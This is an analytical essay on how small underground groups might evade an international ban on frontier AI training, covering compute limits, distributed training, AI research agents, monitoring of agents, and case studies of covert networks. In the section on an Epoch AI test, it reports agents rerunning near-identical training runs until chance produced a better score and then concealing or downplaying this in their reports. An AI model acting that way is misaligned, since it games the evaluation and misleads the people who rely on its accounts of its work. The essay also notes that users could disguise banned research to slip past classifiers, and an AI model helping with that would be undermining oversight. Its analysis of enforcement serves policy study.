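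Small tests can also make a bad method look good. Scher cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, said that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. An underground network might collect hundreds of promising methods without being able to tell which ones mattered. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of the methods they tested gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model that combined the methods achieved only a 7.9-fold gain. If ten members of a network each contributed a method, the total gain might be much smaller than their individual results suggested.

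These findings are more discouraging for someone with a laptop than for someone with 16 H100s. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold for small models that take around 10^16 FLOP to train, which 16 H100s could perform in about two seconds. In about 24 days, the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the estimated gain is thousands of times. A legal cluster could therefore have revealed most of the gains in the study. The transformer was also clearly better than the LSTM even in tiny models, so its inventors could see that it worked long before anyone knew how much it would help at scale.

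These estimates are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 29 million parameters, and they estimated the large gains by extending a trend far beyond their experiments, so a small error in the slope for the LSTM would change the result a lot. They did not test better training data, and their study stops at 2023. The study is good evidence that some methods show their value only in a large test, but poor evidence of how large the next test would need to be.

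### Whether careful thought can replace experiments

A group with few chips could try to make up for the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whether this works depends on whether compute and researchers' labour are what economists call substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, better ideas and more careful design can replace many experiments, but if they are complements, extra thought helps little without enough chips to test the ideas it produces.

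Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their model combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into one measure of research effort:

effort = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight given to compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and strict complements when it is near 0, in which case the scarcer one determines the result. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how far the companies shifted toward compute as it became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period.

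The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them easy substitutes. The second measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, on the theory that researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. That estimate was about zero, which would mean that extra labour can't make up for a lack of compute.

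The value of *σ* matters a great deal for a small group. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a team keeps all its researchers but loses 99.9 percent of its compute. The team still has about a third of its former research effort if *σ* is 2.58, but only a thousandth if *σ* is zero.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right. They had 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on compute for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant over the decade, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. All four companies had far more chips than an underground group would have, so either estimate may not hold for such a group.

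The group's aims matter too. If it wanted to improve the largest models, the second estimate would be more relevant, because the group would not have enough computing power for even one experiment near that size. If it wanted to improve small models, it could test its ideas at full size on its own chips. Improving small models might alone be enough to undermine the ban eventually.

Scher wrote in 2026 that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that improve themselves, treats compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. This distinction is relevant to a small group, which could have enough compute for experiments but only a small fraction of what it needs to train a large model.

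### Starting from somebody else's model

A small group could avoid most of the cost of training by improving an open-weight model. Someone else would already have paid for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The group could then develop new methods for post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers questions and solves problems.

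Barnett left post-training out of his count, but he notes that it has generally taken much less compute. Post-training can also improve a model substantially. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models need more computing power to run, so a group with 16 chips could not run many copies at once.

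Sixteen H100s would need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the most the drafts allow for further training of an existing model. The group would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP, but it could do a lot in the 18 days before reaching that threshold. Further training is probably the most practical way for a few people to produce a more capable model as well as a better method. The group would still depend on what the original model had learned, and could not repeat the pretraining if its method required a different architecture.

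### A new approach that needs little compute

All these estimates assume that AI continues to rely on enormous training runs. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), defends a scenario in which it does not. A small team finds a new approach and builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs so little compute that Byrnes calls it a "brain in a box in a basement".

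The human brain learns without a data centre, which is part of the reason to take this seriously. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues that people who expect a new approach to improve slowly must identify what would hold it back. He cannot think of the kind of obstacle they need, one that would let the approach produce impressive results on the way to human-level AI but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

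That is a weak reason to expect a sudden jump, because an obstacle may be obvious only to people who have tried to build the system. Readers of the post suggested several possible obstacles. The missing ingredient might be an addition to today's language models, and so still need a large model. A very different design might run badly on existing AI chips. The first version could also be so inefficient that researchers would need years to improve it.

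The cost of a single attempt is less of an obstacle. A reply under *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a human brain may perform roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 when the reply appeared, and the writer expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 months to do it. But researchers would probably need many experiments at this scale before one worked, as well as some much larger runs. The expected fall in price also depends on better chips, which the ban would try to prevent.

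One commenter put the chance of such a jump at about 3 percent for a small team with fewer than 32 H100s. The estimate assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first, and it excludes a world in which other groups are deliberately holding back, as they would be under a ban. If large companies had stopped, a small team would no longer have to beat them to the discovery and might have decades to make it. The chance of a discovery in any one year could be lower than today, because fewer people would be looking, but any discovery would be more likely to come from someone working illegally.

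Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this risk. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would fail if someone developed a successful alternative to deep learning, and enforcement would then depend entirely on finding the researchers.

### Training spread over many sites

The other way around the limit would be to combine many small clusters. In ordinary training, chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let separate sites exchange results less often, which makes an ordinary internet connection more practical. Barnett names as an important subject for further study DiLoCo and the methods used to train INTELLECT-1, a language model, across several sites. He thinks progress in this area could seriously weaken limits on training.

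The largest published runs of this kind in 2025 and 2026 produced working language models, but used far less compute than the leading companies' runs. They show that sites far apart can train a model together. They are weaker evidence that an underground project could do the same, because their organisers could recruit participants openly.

If slow connections caused no loss, ten clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, compared with five years for one cluster. A hundred clusters could reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in the same six months. They would contain 1,600 chips and cost about $50 million. In practice the run would take longer, since sites would sometimes drop out and the others would lose time waiting for data.

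*Article II* of the treaty counts networked chips toward the limit of 16, as well as chips in one place. Scher and colleagues use the same definition and include any chips that work together over a network, even a slow one. Sixteen H100s in a garage would become part of an illegal cluster as soon as their owner joined them to another sixteen to train a model. Scher and colleagues also kept the limit low to make it difficult to train a large model on several clusters that were each just below it.

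People might be a bigger problem for such a project than the connections between sites. Every site needs an owner who can afford the chips and somebody to keep them running, and each of those people could inform the police. Ten friends might manage to run such a network, but a hundred strangers with $500,000 each would be much harder to assemble. A government or a very rich patron could own all the sites and pay trusted staff to run them, but a single hidden data centre might be simpler.

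## How AI systems that do research change the problem

A research ban is easier to enforce while research skill is scarce. If only a few thousand people can improve frontier AI, governments can learn their names and offer them other work. But AI companies are now trying to build software that does the same research. A program can be copied in minutes, far less than the years it takes to train a researcher. Someone with a copy and enough chips to run it might not need the skill.

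### From experts and chips to chips alone

Most AI research currently requires both human experts and compute. Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at research, only compute will be necessary. A covert project today has to recruit researchers, and any of them might refuse or later inform on it. After automation, one person with a room full of chips could run the project. The AI systems doing the research would not be deterred by the threat of prison or confide in friends. The police could still punish the owner, but one person would be harder to find than a team.

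AI systems that do research could let more people violate a ban. If software supplied the expertise, people with only basic technical knowledge might be able to do banned research, and access to chips would be the main limit. A tiny minority of researchers might also be able to do much more of the work the whole field did before the ban than they could alone, because each could direct many copies of a program.

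Scher sees one advantage for the authorities, since close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. Few people would object to inspectors reading a program's output, but a law that let them read everything a computer scientist wrote would meet fierce resistance.

Anthropic already monitors its own AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a code editor. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

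Monitoring on this scale is evidently possible when the owner of the chips cooperates, but it does not cover hidden clusters. The privacy objection would also apply again in part, because a transcript of an agent's work usually includes the instructions a person typed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

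OpenAI published newer figures in November. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of assignments to write software for running finished models.

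OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which describes the company's report. OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas for recent models had come from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Staff working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

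Anthropic rates AI's role in a task on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

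Anthropic produced this index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records and messages, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so an error common to both models could affect the whole index. The rise since February is too large to dismiss easily, but 26 percent of the work may not account for an equal share of the progress, since the remaining tasks may include the difficult decisions that everything else depends on.

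METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing. It also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. An underground group might likewise benefit from AI agents long before they could replace its members.

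### Independent tests of whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take on a project without a person steering them. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and further credits for renting chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

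The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

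Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on repeated small improvements to something a computer can score.

In a test published in October, AI agents had to invent a training method, which is closer to what a ban would target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for an hour). Each agent had to devise a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

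Sol's best method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after Owen and Bye excluded improper improvements and adjusted for slower training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and they concealed or played down the repetition in their reports. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during their own training but still fell short of its result, so having the idea was not enough to match it.

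Sixteen H100s would supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days, so an underground group could repeat this test on an undeclared cluster. With the same models, however, it would probably learn little, and its members would need enough expertise to notice the exaggerated results.

In the largest recent experiment, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories shared their work on the platform alphaXiv and produced 936 studies between August and November, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents criticised each other's plans and reran each other's experiments. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with human papers and scored the agents' work higher for rigour but slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45 out of 10). People had set the general directions and the budgets, and the agents often chose familiar topics.

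AI judges may be too generous. One automated reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports that agents completed five projects with local computation on a laptop and that AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. The same doubt applies to those ratings. The projects also applied new technology to social problems and did not try to improve AI.

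### What a small group could do with agents

Agents do better when a computer can check each result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls autoresearch. An agent edits the program that trains a small model, tests the new version, and keeps or discards the change, so no person has to judge each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at training a model comparable to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. A legal cluster could easily train a model that small.

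Anthropic has reported results from an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test does not show that a frontier model would become 52 times cheaper to train, because companies have already removed much of the waste from their own code.

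These tasks suit an underground group unusually well because they take few chips and little judgement. But the methods they produce may help large models much less, and extra agents would contribute little if the group was short of compute rather than labour.

AI companies also spend far more on agents than most private offenders could. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, more than the price of 16 H100s. A group that bought access from a company would leave a record of its work on somebody else's computers.

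Open-weight models avoid both problems, but running them uses chips that the group could otherwise use for experiments. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in Barnett's study, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need at least nine H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A group with 16 chips could run the model but would have at most seven left for experiments. Smaller models leave more chips free and can run on home computers, but they are generally less capable.

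Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in ratings based on people's votes between models' answers, the leading closed model was 3.3 percent ahead in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. With ratings around 1,500, that gap is nearly 50 points, so voters would prefer the closed model about 57 percent of the time. Scher estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

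Neither figure measures research ability, where the gap could be wider. But *Into the Unknown* (2026), which presents a benchmark of open scientific problems, lists the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the frontier agents as of August 2026. Agents in its early experiments often stopped before submitting complete work. A few people with open-weight models could probably automate much of their programming and some of their search for small improvements, but would still have to supply the judgement themselves.

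### Keeping research-capable models out of reach

Scher suggests three ways to stop AI systems from doing banned research. Governments could keep people from building models that can do this research, stop such models from spreading, or limit which models may run on the monitored chips.

To keep developers from building such models, an agreement might cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. Testers would also have to train each model further before measuring it, because someone else could do the same after its release. Scher acknowledges that no test can currently establish the most a model can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. The cap on code would also make future models worse at ordinary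 programming, one of their most popular uses, and would not affect models that already exist.

Stopping the spread of capable models would require better security at AI companies and rules against publishing weights (a model's trained parameters). An offender would then need both unmonitored chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to hold against a well-resourced government. He cites a precedent for controlling software. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. Governments can agree to such controls, but customs officers can't intercept every copy of a file.

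Monitored chips could be limited to models on a permitted list, models not on a forbidden list, or models up to a maximum size. A forbidden list would miss any model whose research ability nobody had noticed, so Scher leans toward a permitted list. A developer could get a model onto that list by filtering AI research out of its training data, removing that knowledge after training, or training the model to refuse to do AI research, but none of these methods is robust yet. The chips would also have to provide proof of which model they were running. Copy protection on films and music, the nearest precedent, has a poor record.

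If a ban covered only particular models, a banned project might switch to the best model still permitted. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August. After it put extra restrictions on Astra, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall.

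Inspectors could also use automated classifiers to check users' prompts and a model's answers for banned research. Users might disguise the work, for example by describing a training method as a problem in pure mathematics. Classifiers, like lists of models, also depend on finding the chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Scher thinks classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

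### Why the date of a ban matters

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, so a ban would leave people with the models they had already downloaded. Suppose a closed model becomes able to do AI research on its own, and open-weight models would match it some months later. If governments stop new open-weight releases before then, an underground group would have to steal a capable model or build one. If they act later, the group may already have a copy.

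OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeded and open-weight models were six months behind, a comparable open-weight model would appear around September 2028. Both assumptions are uncertain, and OpenAI describes a researcher that would work under human supervision, so the first version might not let an amateur do the work of a team of experts.

Models already in circulation could still become more capable after an early ban. The MIRI drafts allow further training within limits, and people can improve the software around a model without changing its weights. Kirgis and colleagues list one experiment that automatically improved the tools and instructions of an AI research loop. A model that was poor at research when the ban began might become useful for it several years later.

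MIRI concludes that governments should act soon. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* warns that AI systems that can do research would be easy to copy and might run on modest hardware. MIRI acknowledges that plans for a later halt exist, but says they are more likely to fail and would restrict personal freedom more. A government that waited for clearer proof of danger would have a stronger case for those restrictions, but the proof might come from a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

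Governments could restrict the release of weights for models that can do research before they agreed on the rest of a ban. That would take away tools that universities and small companies use for legitimate work. It would also need wide international support, because DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM all come from Chinese companies, and an American rule alone would leave some of the strongest open-weight models available.

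## How underground networks share work and how they have been broken up

Someone who finds a better training method at home can't do much with it alone. She needs people with more chips to test whether it still helps in a larger model, and people with other methods to test whether the gains can be combined. Each person who makes her work more useful could also expose her. Scholars of covert networks, meaning groups whose members hide who they are or what they do together, have studied this conflict in drug gangs, terrorist groups and price-fixing rings. Their findings only partly apply to secret AI research, which differs from all of these.

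### What members need from one another

An underground research network first has to recruit members. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014) reviews the literature and finds a common view that covert groups grow out of existing friendships, families and workplaces, because members prefer people they already trust. AI researchers have plenty of these ties from sharing offices and writing papers together, though the author lists of their papers make the coauthorships public.

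Passing on a result is easier than checking it. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Checking a result takes more contact, because a colleague who can't reproduce an improvement needs the code, the settings and the record of earlier failures, and will probably have questions. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail that a search could uncover.

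Members also need to know whose results are worth several days of computing time on their chips. In ordinary science, a researcher's name and publication record help others decide. Members of an underground group could use false names, but a member can build a reputation under a false name only by continuing to use it, and each new result gives investigators another clue to who he is.

According to the sociologist Nick Crossley, members of a dense network, where most people know each other, trust one another more and can enforce rules about secrecy, but a single informant can give the police access to much of the group. He notes that a sparse network limits what each member can betray but makes communication slower and less reliable. Groups sometimes try to combine the two by forming small cells with few links between them. According to insiders' accounts, the Provisional IRA's attempts to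 do this in the early 1970s often failed because members of different cells already knew each other. Frontier AI researchers would have the same problem because so many of them have worked for the same few companies.

### Hubs, cells and open exchange

In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) modeled the conflict between communication and secrecy by giving each possible network a score for each. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that the best network is the one with the highest product of the two scores.

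The communication score is 1 if every member can contact every other directly, and lower if messages must pass through other people. The secrecy score is the share of the group that the police can be expected to miss if they catch one member at random and trace each of her contacts with probability *q*. In a group of *n* people who all talk to each other, the product of the two scores is (*n* − 1)(1 − *q*)/*n*. If everybody talks only to one central person, it is (*n* − 2*q*)/(2*n*). For ten members, this gives the following scores.

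| Arrangement | Police trace 10 percent of contacts | Police trace 90 percent of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in contact | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| One central member | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The two arrangements are equally good when *q* is one half, whatever the size of the group. Open exchange is better below that point and a hub is better above it. If central members are also more likely to attract attention, the best structures are rings, wheels and small clusters around a central person.

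A hub would be awkward for research because one person would have to read and judge everyone's results and decide who should see them. That person's time and taste would limit the whole group. Yet covert groups with complicated work may depend on hubs more than legal organisations do. Baker and Faulkner (1993) studied three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The turbine conspiracy was the most centralised of the three, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, although economic theory suggested that such a complex business would work best with decentralised decisions. The simpler switchgear and transformer conspiracies were more decentralised.

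Courts were more likely to convict people in the decentralised conspiracies, and those with the most contacts were at greatest risk. In the turbine ring, top executives were especially vulnerable. By analogy, an underground research group might depend on a few organisers whose arrest would badly damage it. But researchers might have to discuss results every week for years, whereas price-fixers only had to agree on bids.

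In 2007, the criminologist Carlo Morselli and his colleagues described the conflict as a trade-off between efficiency and security. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) explains that evidence is mixed for a clear division between drug traffickers, who are commonly thought to accept more contact because they need quick returns, and terrorists, who are thought to be able to wait and stay better hidden. An underground research group would have no customers expecting a delivery and could wait if a ban lasted decades.

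Manzi and Calderoni simulated drug-trafficking organisations over five years, using data from a large police investigation in Naples. Efficient groups did better when arrests were light, and secretive groups were more likely to survive when arrests were heavy. If this applied to research, heavy policing would leave the groups that shared least and therefore learned slowly, so it could slow progress even without finding everybody. The comparison is imperfect because a drug organisation can replace a street dealer far more easily than a research group can replace an expert.

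The evidence for all of this theory is weak. Oliver found that many claims about covert networks were untested, and that nobody had shown that members could plan a network's structure or even see the whole of it. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) adds that secrecy prevents researchers from surveying such networks directly. Researchers often have to work from police records, which contain only what investigators noticed and chose to keep.

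### How long a group can keep a secret

A simple model shows why larger groups are harder to keep secret. Suppose each of *n* members independently has the same yearly chance *p* of exposing the group, whether by informing, boasting or making a mistake. The group then stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). If *p* is 1 percent, a group of ten has about a 61 percent chance of staying secret for five years, while a group of a hundred has about a 0.7 percent chance.

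One percent is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest *p* consistent with that. The results ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0245 percent, far below one percent.

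Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting nearly everyone who might have known. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. For the FBI scandal he used 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis in question. Putting 28 into his formula raises *p* to about 0.44 percent. The next table applies the different values to the simple model.

| Yearly chance of exposure per member | Ten members stay secret for five years | A hundred members stay secret for five years |
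|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (illustration) | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.44 percent (FBI, 28 agents) | 80% | 11% |
| 0.0245 percent (FBI, 500 staff) | 99% | 88% |
| 0.0004 percent (PRISM, 30,000 staff) | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people soon become untenable. Five weeks later, he corrected his equations for groups whose size changes and said his conclusions stood. For a network of a hundred people, the answer depends almost entirely on which row is most accurate.

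Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that such estimates are unsound. Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, and nobody knows how many others have stayed hidden. This makes *p* look too high, while counting whole agencies makes it look too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Hagen also cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who argued that the people who exposed the three secrets were outsiders to the plot who happened to work nearby. An underground researcher would therefore have to worry about flatmates and colleagues as well as the other members.

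Hagen objects that a leak may change nothing. Before Edward Snowden leaked documents about the National Security Agency in 2013, three other people had revealed parts of its surveillance, and most of the press and public paid little attention. This objection is stronger for covert state projects, because the government running them can ignore or silence a whistleblower. A private network would be hiding from the police, who would want the information and might pay for it.

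The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Friends who recruit friends probably share similar loyalties, so some groups will have more reliable members than others. Suppose half of all hundred-member networks have a *p* of 0.2 percent and the other half 1.8 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but about 18 percent of the networks now last five years, compared with 0.7 percent if every network has a *p* of 1 percent. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes his model as memoryless, meaning that a group that has kept quiet for years is as likely to be exposed next year as a new one. In practice, careless groups would tend to fail early, and the survivors would be harder to expose.

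Members can also fail together. One arrest might frighten several others into cooperating with police, and police who gained control of a shared server could identify everyone who used it. Either event could destroy a network of any size in a day. The model also leaves out detection from outside the network, which is how investigators found some of the networks described next.

### What happened to four networks

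None of the four was a secret research group, but each resembles one in some respect.

| Network | What it shared | How authorities found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci-Hub | Copies of research papers | Its founder worked under her own name | It outlasted court orders but later added few papers |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | Markets for drugs and other illegal goods | An email address and a tip from a security company | Users moved to other markets |
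| ANOM | Encrypted phones | The FBI ran it from the start | Police made more than 800 arrests |
| A.Q. Khan's network | Nuclear designs, parts and advice | Intelligence agencies penetrated it | It collapsed after supplying several countries |

Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, founded Sci-Hub in 2011 to give free access to papers that publishers charge for. By March 2017 it held 85 percent of the articles in subscription journals, as Himmelstein and colleagues reported in *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (2018). A federal court in New York ordered the site to stop in 2015 and awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million in 2017. Elbakyan was outside the court's reach and did not pay. When the site lost a web address, it moved to another.

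A case in India had more effect on the supply of new papers. In December 2020 Elbakyan promised a Delhi court that she would not upload more of the plaintiffs' articles, and updates largely stopped. She hoped to win the case, which gave her a reason to cooperate. In August 2025 the court ordered Indian internet providers to block the site, but the old collection remained available elsewhere because other people had copied it.

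AlphaBay was the largest illegal market on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through software designed to hide their location. American prosecutors wrote in a forfeiture complaint that its founder, Alexandre Cazes, had left his personal email address in the header of a welcome message to new users. Thai police arrested him in July 2017. Dutch police had meanwhile followed a lead from the security company Bitdefender to Hansa, a rival market. They secretly took control of Hansa two weeks before AlphaBay closed and ran it for about a month.

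Many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported an eightfold rise in new members there. The Dutch police, who had secretly taken over Hansa, could now collect these members' messages and delivery addresses. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, later found that sellers who had fled AlphaBay soon reappeared on other markets. Most Hansa sellers either did not reappear or had changed their online identities so thoroughly that nobody could recognise them. A seller who starts again under a new name loses his reputation, so the secret takeover did damage that simply closing AlphaBay had not.

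In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), ElBahrawy and colleagues followed Bitcoin payments through 24 sudden market closures and found that trade continued as users moved quickly to surviving markets, especially the largest. The most active users were the most likely to move. People doing banned research might do the same if police shut down one forum, although they would need another group worth joining.

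Police can also learn more about a network by delaying arrests. *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) studies a Montreal investigation in which police seized 11 drug shipments over two years and arrested nobody until the final phase. Delaying arrests in an AI case would have a particular drawback, because members could keep improving and sharing methods while investigators watched.

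In the ANOM operation, police supplied the network. In 2018, the FBI closed a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. An informant then offered the FBI a new phone system he had been developing, and the FBI and the Australian police arranged for it to send them a copy of every message. Criminals recommended the phones to each other, and a buyer generally had to know another criminal to get one. After investigators closed a competing service in March 2021, ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 within three months, according to the FBI's court affidavit.

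The police ended the operation that June after collecting 27 million messages. The system had spread through trust between criminals, and it exposed thousands of users at once, which a model of independent leaks would not predict. But ANOM did not end the market for such phones. Police in Europe dismantled two more encrypted services, Ghost and Matrix, in 2024.

The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the closest case to banned research because it shared knowledge. Khan obtained designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme and later supplied designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 for trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality. Investigators knew about him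 two decades before the network collapsed, but he lived in Pakistan, which would not hand him over.

American and British intelligence agencies penetrated the network. In October 2003 they arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon. Malaysian police found that a local factory had made many of the parts, and its managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A large supply network could therefore include many workers who did not know its purpose and so could not reveal it.

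*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) recommended targeting the hubs of nuclear supply networks, and the collapse of Khan's network suggests that this can work. But designs were harder to contain. Investigators later found electronic copies of an advanced warhead design on the computers of Swiss members of the network, and nobody could establish how many other copies existed.

### Why research is harder to hide than files

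Sci-Hub needed very few trusted people. Someone who downloads a paper can see in seconds whether it is the right one, without knowing who supplied it or speaking to another user. One determined organiser outside the reach of hostile courts can keep such a service running for years. An underground archive of banned algorithms could work the same way and would be much smaller.

Producing the algorithms takes more trust. A false claim about a training method can waste weeks of a small group's computing, and even an honest result from a small experiment may not hold in a larger model. A group needs members who will say that a result is wrong, explain why, and share the failures that people usually leave out of a paper. An informant who joined would learn far more from those conversations than from a list of downloads.

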